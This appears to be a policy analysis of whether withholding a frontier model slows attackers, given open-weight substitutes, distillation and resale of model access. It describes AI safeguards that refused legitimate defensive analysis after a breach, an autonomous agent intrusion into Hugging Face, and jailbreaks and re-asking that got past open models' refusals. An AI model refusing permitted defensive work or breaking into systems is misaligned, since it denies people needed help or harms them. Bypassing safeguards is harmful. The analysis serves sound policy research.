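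Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long defended open models, went too far when he wrote that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He repeated the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), while admitting that he was nervous about his view of the danger and was not a security expert. The evidence does support a near match in building exploits, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Closed models had also improved by then, though only modestly at first. In June, Mythos 5 solved 37% of CyScenarioBench, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview.

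### Why a single number misleads

Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, in percent, show how widely the gap varies from task to task:

| Test | What it asks for | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 89.6 |
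| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |

A test can show little difference between two models that both score above 90%. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, describes GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of leading American models. That is about right for science questions but badly wrong for exploits. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of tests to track the gap over time, because each test reflects the period when it was written.

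SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can tune their models to it, deliberately or not. GLM-5.2 trails by 14 points on that benchmark and by 38 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Some of that difference may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark finds Kimi K3's performance brittle and suspects this kind of tuning.

Estimates of the gap vary more outside hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, although its hacking ability matched that of a model released only four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind across several fields in CAISI's tests, according to Signal and Syntax, but five months behind on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months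 between January and May 2026.

In biology, GLM-5.2 was again only a few months behind, this time compared with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* attributes this finding to the nonprofit SaferAI. Even a longer lag might offer little protection. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that frontier models already beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions. People without a scientific background who used these models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If that level of help is what makes a model dangerous, an open-weight model that trails the 2026 frontier by several months may already provide it, though writing a workable protocol is still far from carrying it out in a laboratory.

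**Hardware** requirements make some users wait longer. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run on a laptop. But an attacker can rent a model by the token from a hosting company, and AISI's $46 run and the $1,000 Firefox attack show how little that can cost. Renting gives the hosting company a chance to notice the attack, so for a single operation, the main advantage of owning the hardware is privacy.

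A skilled group with good **tools built around its model** may be closer to the frontier than any lag measured with standard tools suggests. These tools, called "scaffolds", are software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and split a job into parts. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40%. Historically, a new model with only basic tools performed worse than the previous generation with the best ones. The advantage of the best scaffolds had shrunk in AISI's later data, perhaps because the test was becoming too easy.

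Two other influences on the gap are distillation from American models, which may narrow it, and shortages of advanced chips, which may widen it.

### Did small open models reproduce Mythos's discoveries?

R Street argues that older open-weight models could already do what Mythos Preview did, in which case withholding it achieved very little. Within weeks of the April announcement, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results from using older, freely available models to examine the same software. Aisle likened its method to having many merely competent investigators cover all of the code, instead of relying on a single outstanding one to pick the right spot.

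The main reply is that recognising a flaw in code you have been shown is much easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI describes Aisle's claim as being that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", used nine flaws that Mythos had found. The blogger confirmed that several models could identify every one when told where to look and what to look for, so he had to test them without those hints to get a meaningful result.

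Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed. A small model that always spots the flaw, but also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, will produce about 500 false alarms along with the real discovery, and someone has to check them all. Running many such models is useful only if there is an easy way to dismiss the false alarms. Mythos Preview seems to have been unusually good at telling real flaws from false alarms, because it could often prove a flaw was real by building an exploit.

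Even so, the sceptics have a good case on discovery. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI also points out that spending on the search surged at the same time as reported flaws did after April, with up to $100 million of it in credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

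The argument fails for exploitation. ExploitBench gives every model the flaw at the outset, so the models don't have to find it, yet in July GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still could not turn any of the flaws into code execution. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore denied outsiders a great deal of help in exploiting flaws but little in finding them, at least until GLM-5.3 came out.

### Weaker models with weaker safeguards

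The danger from a substitute depends on both its capability and whether it complies with an attacker's requests. The Chinese open-weight models mostly complied with such requests.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without the malicious framing. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network.

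Z.ai's two-week delay does not seem to have changed much for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is again evaluating a competitor's model here, but the result agrees with what both governments found in the earlier Chinese models. All these figures understate the problem, because anyone who runs the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

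A weaker model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one. The leading American models score 76% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 scores 32%. If Kimi K3 blocks nothing, an American model would have to let through more than roughly 42% of an attacker's requests to be the better tool. A public model with working filters should let through far fewer. A cut-off that moves an attacker from such a model to Kimi K3 may well make the attacker more dangerous.

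The calculation is weak because it treats every point on the test as equally harmful. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution, so its cooperation could not make up for its lack of skill in the most serious attacks on that test. GLM-5.3 leaves attackers with much less of a trade-off between skill and cooperation, since it has weak safeguards and builds exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview.

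## Can blocked users still reach or copy the restricted model?

A blocked user doesn't need a substitute if someone resells access to the restricted model. A rival developer can also use resold access to train its own model on the restricted model's answers. Resale ends when the reseller loses its accounts, but the developer keeps the model it has already trained.

### Resold access

OpenAI began blocking requests from China to its developer service in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason for the ban.

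Other American developers are less strict. On 9 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed selling advanced AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The Pentagon lists all three companies as linked to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is contesting its listing. The sales were legal because the export rules applied to mainland China but not Singapore. A few of the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 and Fable, were off limits, but a large Chinese company could legally buy the models just below them.

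Smaller customers use resellers, known in China as "transfer stations". ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found them openly selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, so some blocked users pay less than lawful ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes the low prices to resellers using stolen credentials, selling customers' conversations as training data, and substituting other models for the one advertised. Some buyers therefore never reach the restricted model, and an attacker who does may leave the reseller with a record of the attack.

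Most of the demand is probably unrelated to attacks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of these resellers, points to the many academics who submit papers to AI conferences from regions where the leading models are not officially sold.

Developers can detect resale but struggle to stop it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave Claude to dozens of life-science researchers, some of them at military institutions, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used a more permissive competing model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its users thus had the better model for most of their work and the other for the rest, the kind of combination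 that Williams and colleagues expected to benefit bad actors.

Safety filters hindered some of these users more than the regional ban did. Another researcher in a blocked region, who was working on a dangerous influenza virus, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.

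Vetting customers seems to have worked better than blocking regions. Anthropic found no malicious use of the Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, though it can only report what it detected. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. It did not name the group or describe what the group did. Outsiders have far fewer ways to reach a model limited to about 50 organisations than one on public sale, but they could still get in through any of those organisations or Anthropic's vendors.

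### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better code. It collects a large set of programming problems, sends them to a stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the "student") to predict the rest one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The most useful answers include the reasoning the teacher writes out before its conclusion. American companies now try to hide or summarise this reasoning.

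The developer then usually trains the student with reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The teacher's answers help little at this stage because the student has to learn from its own attempts.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). American companies object when competitors distil their models, which breaches their terms of service. A Chinese compliance professional told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). In July, Nvidia,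 Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a standard research method with unauthorised data collection.

Distillation copies only part of a model, and the copier still needs chips, staff and most of a training programme. Someone who stole the weights would not have to train the model. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. Related secrets have already leaked. An intruder read internal messages at OpenAI in 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers.

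### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

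Anthropic published counts later that month and again in September. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
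| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's later campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, but the figures cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns.

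Anthropic says that, besides collecting training data from Claude, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to it and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage. Some people who appeared to have switched to a Chinese substitute were therefore using the restricted American model without knowing it.

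Resale also helps developers copy the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of conversations that intermediaries had recorded. Buying transcripts lets a developer obtain Claude's answers without opening an account.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry did respond to an earlier accusation against Moonshot. It said the Americans had no evidence, ignored how quickly Chinese models had followed American ones, and applied a double standard, since American companies also distil Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Beijing rejected further American accusations in September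 without addressing the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The ministry's point about timing has some merit for Kimi K3. White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). But Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days in June and fifteen in July before Moonshot released K3. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably came out too late for distillation from it to have any effect. Anthropic's September report mostly describes copying from its older Opus models. Moonshot could have used some Fable answers late in training, but they are unlikely to explain most of what K3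 can do.

### How much does copying contribute?

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the boldest claim, that distillation is the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. These show that the companies want the data, but not how much it improves their models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, although R1 came out about seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates of those models, but they don't say so.

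Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, reaches a similar view after converting Anthropic's February counts of exchanges into amounts of training data. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model, and could noticeably improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would yield 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so Lambert's estimate may be too low for the campaigns discovered since.

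Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer reach similar general ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well for smaller student models. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%.

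Lambert expects copying to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and he notes that the strongest model is often not the best one to copy from. Copying still helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data or experience, and that field could well be a newly dangerous one.

### Does withholding slow the substitutes too?

If rivals learn partly from American models, the capability gap depends on what American companies release. Suppose a Chinese developer needs six months to match a new model when it can copy from it and eight when it can't. If the model were withheld, a forecast based on the usual six-month lag would be two months too short. MiniMax's behaviour gives this argument some support. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Epoch AI also expects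 rivals to find it harder to keep up if leading companies reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse at building exploits, and The Decoder suggests that copying from Claude may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little on that subject. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into the model's hacking skills. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

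In less than five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet Anthropic saw no attempt to distil either Mythos model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's leading model. It used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Withholding Mythos and protecting Fable may have delayed Z.ai, but did not stop it from learning enough from another company's model. Restricting one company's models will do little to slow copying while a competitor sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

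Rivals can also progress without copying another model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason through reinforcement learning alone. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the result rougher. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, adds that Chinese companies could pay experts to write the training data they now copy, though that might take a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that researchers in China said the local data suppliers they had tried were poor. The article still predicts that restricted releases of Mythos or Fable will be only a temporary setback, mainly for independent developers, because large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi suggest that large companies also find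 copying useful.

Withholding a model therefore probably delays a substitute, but nobody has measured by how much. The delay should be longest when the model is well ahead of every other model on sale and its developer keeps it from the general public. Banning only Chinese customers achieves much less, since resellers can pass them the model's answers.

### Smuggled goods and copied models

Lambert thinks it is far easier to get access to a banned model than to smuggle tens of thousands of AI chips and set them up. But a model's developer can close each offending account it identifies, while a chip manufacturer usually can't switch off a smuggled chip. Closing accounts makes copying harder but doesn't necessarily stop it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Toner warns that stricter checks are likely to flag legitimate work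 too.

A smuggled chip benefits only whoever controls it, but if a developer trains a model on Claude's saved answers and publishes the weights, anyone can use that model, including to train the next one. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an analysis by the think tank CSIS, which found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. Those developers run the models on machines cut off from outside networks, so no American company could stop them by closing an account, however much of the models' ability came from American ones.

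## Whom does withholding delay?

Resale, copying and foreign releases help blocked users get around a restriction, but an intelligence service can use these routes sooner than a volunteer who maintains free software. In Commey's mathematical model of this difference, withholding can leave defenders further behind the attackers it targets. Whether release would then be better depends on several other conditions, especially how much harm less capable attackers would do. Commey had no measurements of these conditions and used illustrative values.

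### Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries (S), such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when they can't get the original model. Opportunistic attackers (O) use whatever tools are cheap and easy, so more of them appear when a capable model becomes public. Distributed defenders (D) are the many organisations and volunteers who keep software secure, often with little money.

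Other writers draw the line between S and O loosely. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that most didn't explain labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". The developer Magic was more specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. According to Zhang, the think tank RAND uses five tiers and defines the second, "professional opportunistic", as one proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. That person would be hard to place in either of Commey's groups.

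Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that only highly capable states would soon get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. Its report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, also predicts that skilled criminals will get around models' safeguards and sell the result to novices as a service. A novice who can rent such a tool doesn't need to find or run a substitute model.

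Some opportunists may not even need to rent. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from. Uren thinks the hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. This judgement is untested, but it is plausible for the ordinary hacking involved.

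Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. The sample includes only Claude users who were caught. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse.

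These findings make the difference in attacking skill less clear, but Commey's distinction is about the ability to get a substitute. Even if a teenager with the same model could now write an exploit as good as a state's, the state can steal weights, pay for computing and wait.

### From waiting times to welfare

Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the model to itself or a restricted group, and everyone else has to find a substitute.
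- **Defender-first window.** Chosen defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes the weights immediately, with almost no safeguards.

Commey calculates each policy's discounted welfare by adding up the benefits of access over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Part of the harm depends on the gap between what sophisticated adversaries can do and what defenders can do, and the rest comes from misuse by opportunists. Commey discounts later benefits and harms at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as the same harm today.

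Each group finds a substitute at an acquisition rate, λ. Its chance of finding one in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, and its average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Commey's baseline sets the rate at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), so adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

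The chance that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With the baseline values, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year, and defenders a 50% chance.

### Who gains from a restriction, and who gains from release

If the developer publishes the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both have the model from the first day. If it withholds the model, each group has to wait, and after discounting gets only a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of that access. On the baseline values, this fraction is 73% for sophisticated adversaries and 67% for defenders.

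The fraction rises with λ, so withholding leaves sophisticated adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). If defenders find substitutes faster, they have more access.

Withholding takes more discounted access from defenders than from adversaries, but it still cuts adversaries' access by 27%. It therefore helps if the main danger is the total amount of capability in hostile hands, but it could do harm if the main concern is whether defenders keep up.

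A policymaker may care more about the effect on a particular date. Suppose a model adds an amount of useful capability q to anyone who has it. Compared with withholding, release raises a group's expected capability at time t by q·exp(−λt), where exp(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have been without a substitute. If q is 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to sophisticated adversaries' expected capability after a year and 0.50 to defenders'. Both figures shrink over time because more of each group would have found a substitute anyway.

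Commey gives two cases in which release helps adversaries more than defenders. In the first, defenders are much faster (λ_S = 0.2, λ_D = 1.5), and after a year release adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. In the second, adversaries are faster (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5) but the model is much more useful for attack (q = 5 for adversaries, 1 for defenders), and release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

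Opportunists complicate any argument for release based on this formula. If they have almost no way to find a substitute, their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full q. Release is therefore most useful to slow attackers, for the same reason that it looks good for slow defenders.

### The point at which release beats control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less control achieves against them. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, Commey looks for the value of λ_S above which broad release gives higher welfare than control.

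The calculation starts from a world in which adversaries could never find a substitute. Broad release would then have some net cost, after counting its benefits to defenders and everyone else. Divide that cost by the harm that adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day onwards, and call the result θ. Broad release beats control when

λ_S > ρθ/(1 − θ).

For example, if θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, and release is better if adversaries would otherwise find a substitute in less than 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold rises to 3.15, and release is better only if they would otherwise find one in under about four months on average. A foreign model expected in eight months would justify release in the first case but not in the second.

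There may be no threshold. If opportunists would do enough damage, or irreversible losses are large enough, θ is at least 1 and control is better no matter how quickly adversaries find a substitute. If the benefits of release are large enough, θ is zero or negative and release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. An argument for release that cites only a foreign competitor therefore lacks the information needed to show that a threshold exists.

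More productive defenders lower the threshold, under a condition that Commey's baseline easily meets. Extra maintainers can protect programs in different languages and countries that a single company might not reach by running more copies of its own model. But they add protection only if they use their access to produce working repairs.

### Can chosen defenders act in time?

A defender-first window, in which defenders get access to a model before the public does, is meant to avoid the choice between giving the model to everyone and giving it to nobody. Defenders get an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before sophisticated adversaries get a substitute.

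Let μ be the rate at which chosen defenders deploy protection, so that their average time is 1/μ, and let τ be the length of the window in years. The chance that neither side has succeeded by time t is exp(−(μ + λ_S)t). In the next short moment dt, defenders succeed with probability μ·dt. Adding up these small chances from the start of the window to the end gives the chance that defenders act in time:

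μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's example has slow defenders (μ = 0.5), fast adversaries (λ_S = 4) and a one-year window. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 11.1%, and the second is nearly 1, so defenders have about an 11% chance of winning the race within the year. A longer window would barely help, because defenders would win only one race in nine even with unlimited time.

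The formula gives a higher chance of success when defenders deploy faster. The next two calculations are illustrations and do not come from Commey's paper. The first uses Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year (an average of 4.8 months) and a six-month window. It assumes adversaries need 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's range for how far open-weight models lag on hacking. λ_S is then about 2.18, and the chance of success is about 48%.

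Suppose instead that the substitute always arrives after exactly 5.5 months. Defenders' chance of acting in time is then 1 − exp(−2.5 × 5.5/12), or about 68%. The earlier calculation has the same average wait, but its constant rate gives adversaries a 17% chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 30% chance in the first two. A constant rate may suit theft, which could happen at any time, but it fits foreign development poorly, because a developer is unlikely to train a comparable model within weeks. Commey's formula may therefore be too pessimistic about short windows when the main threat is a foreign release. The 68% also depends on the assumed deployment rate, and real patching may be slower.

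*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a competing analysis, puts more weight on timing. It treats release as a game in which a developer chooses the release window, and an attacker and a defender then compete over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and distribute a patch, and wait for users to install it. As the AI model available to both sides improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender was hardly better off.

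If the developer gives Mythos Preview to defenders first, the frequency falls back to 0.27. The best window under these assumptions is about 168 days. But Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker has nothing better than the previous generation of models until the window closes. In less than five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so a real attacker could have had a near match before day 168. Landolt and colleagues also took their success rates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, not from observed attacks.

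The two models give different results when both sides get the same tool. On Commey's baseline values, publishing safeguarded weights adds 1.10 to adversaries' capability and about 1.31 to defenders', so defenders pull ahead on the first day. In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders gain almost nothing on net because repairs take time to reach users. When Commey added delays before each group could use the published weights, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

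### A state that already holds a substitute

Suppose a hostile state has already built, stolen or downloaded an adequate substitute. Withholding the original now takes nothing away from it, so λ_S no longer matters. What remains is a comparison between the yearly gains from release and its costs. Safeguarded release gives higher welfare when

extra defence + other benefits − extra opportunistic misuse > ρ × one-off loss.

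With ρ at 0.35, a one-off loss of 1 unit justifies control unless release brings a net gain of more than 0.35 units a year. A government could therefore have good reason to withhold a model that its main rival already matches, to guard against terrorists, criminals or irreversible losses, but it could not honestly justify the policy as a way to slow that rival.

The result applies only to tasks for which the state's substitute is adequate, and only if the state already has that substitute. Withholding could still deny the state help with other tasks, such as building exploits. If officials don't expect the state to have a substitute until next year, withholding can still cause some delay.

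Defenders can lack a usable model even when they are allowed to buy one. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's account, which Brookings quotes, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of this work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The team finished the analysis with a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

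A Chinese substitute thus helped an American company investigate an attack. OpenAI's investigation later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its research models, which it had never released and had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. We can't infer from one incident how often safeguards block defensive work, and releasing the research model publicly might not have prevented anything. But the incident does show that how long a defender waits depends on which uses a supplier allows, as well as which models it sells.

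### Which policy wins in the model?

With the baseline values, the defender-first window ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two years and warns against treating the length as a recommendation.

To see how much this ranking depended on the chosen values, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread evenly across each input's range. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

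These shares are not probabilities that each policy is best. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing arguments, and nobody knows whether the true values are equally likely to fall anywhere within them. The shares also depend on the ranges, so an advocate of either policy could raise its share by changing them. Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time when Commey narrowed the ranges, but 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

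It is more useful to see which inputs change the result. This table shows how often controlled access won when each input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range:

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse under open release | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
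| One-off losses under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Faster adversaries weaken the case for control, as the formulas predict, but opportunistic misuse affects it much more. In this model, the best reason for withholding is that it stops people who have no alternative, whereas arguments about foreign substitutes are usually about rival states and other capable attackers.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

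The model's weakest assumption for this question is that these opportunists never find a foreign substitute, although sophisticated adversaries and defenders can. Under controlled access, Commey fixes opportunists' misuse indefinitely at 4% of what it would be with minimally restricted weights. If Uren is right that a careless hacker can already use a local Qwen model, the model overstates how much withholding reduces this misuse.

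Suppose opportunists find a substitute after one year on average, and their misuse then rises to the level it would have reached under safeguarded release. By a rough estimate using Commey's discount rate, withholding would prevent only about a quarter as much of their misuse as it does in Commey's model. If the foreign substitute had weaker safeguards than the withheld model, the benefit could be even smaller.

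Commey's version of controlled access also gives ordinary defenders nothing until they find a substitute. Mythos 5 was handled similarly, but anyone could buy Fable 5 before the cut-off. The four policies leave out public sale of a closed model, which is how most people use the leading American models. Open weights can do better than near-total withholding in Commey's model without being better than a monitored public service.

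Commey's model also treats access as all or nothing, so it has no place for a partial substitute, which is what Kimi K3 was for building exploits. Being able to download a model may not make it an adequate substitute either. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small disagreement about what counts as adequate could move the date of substitution by months.

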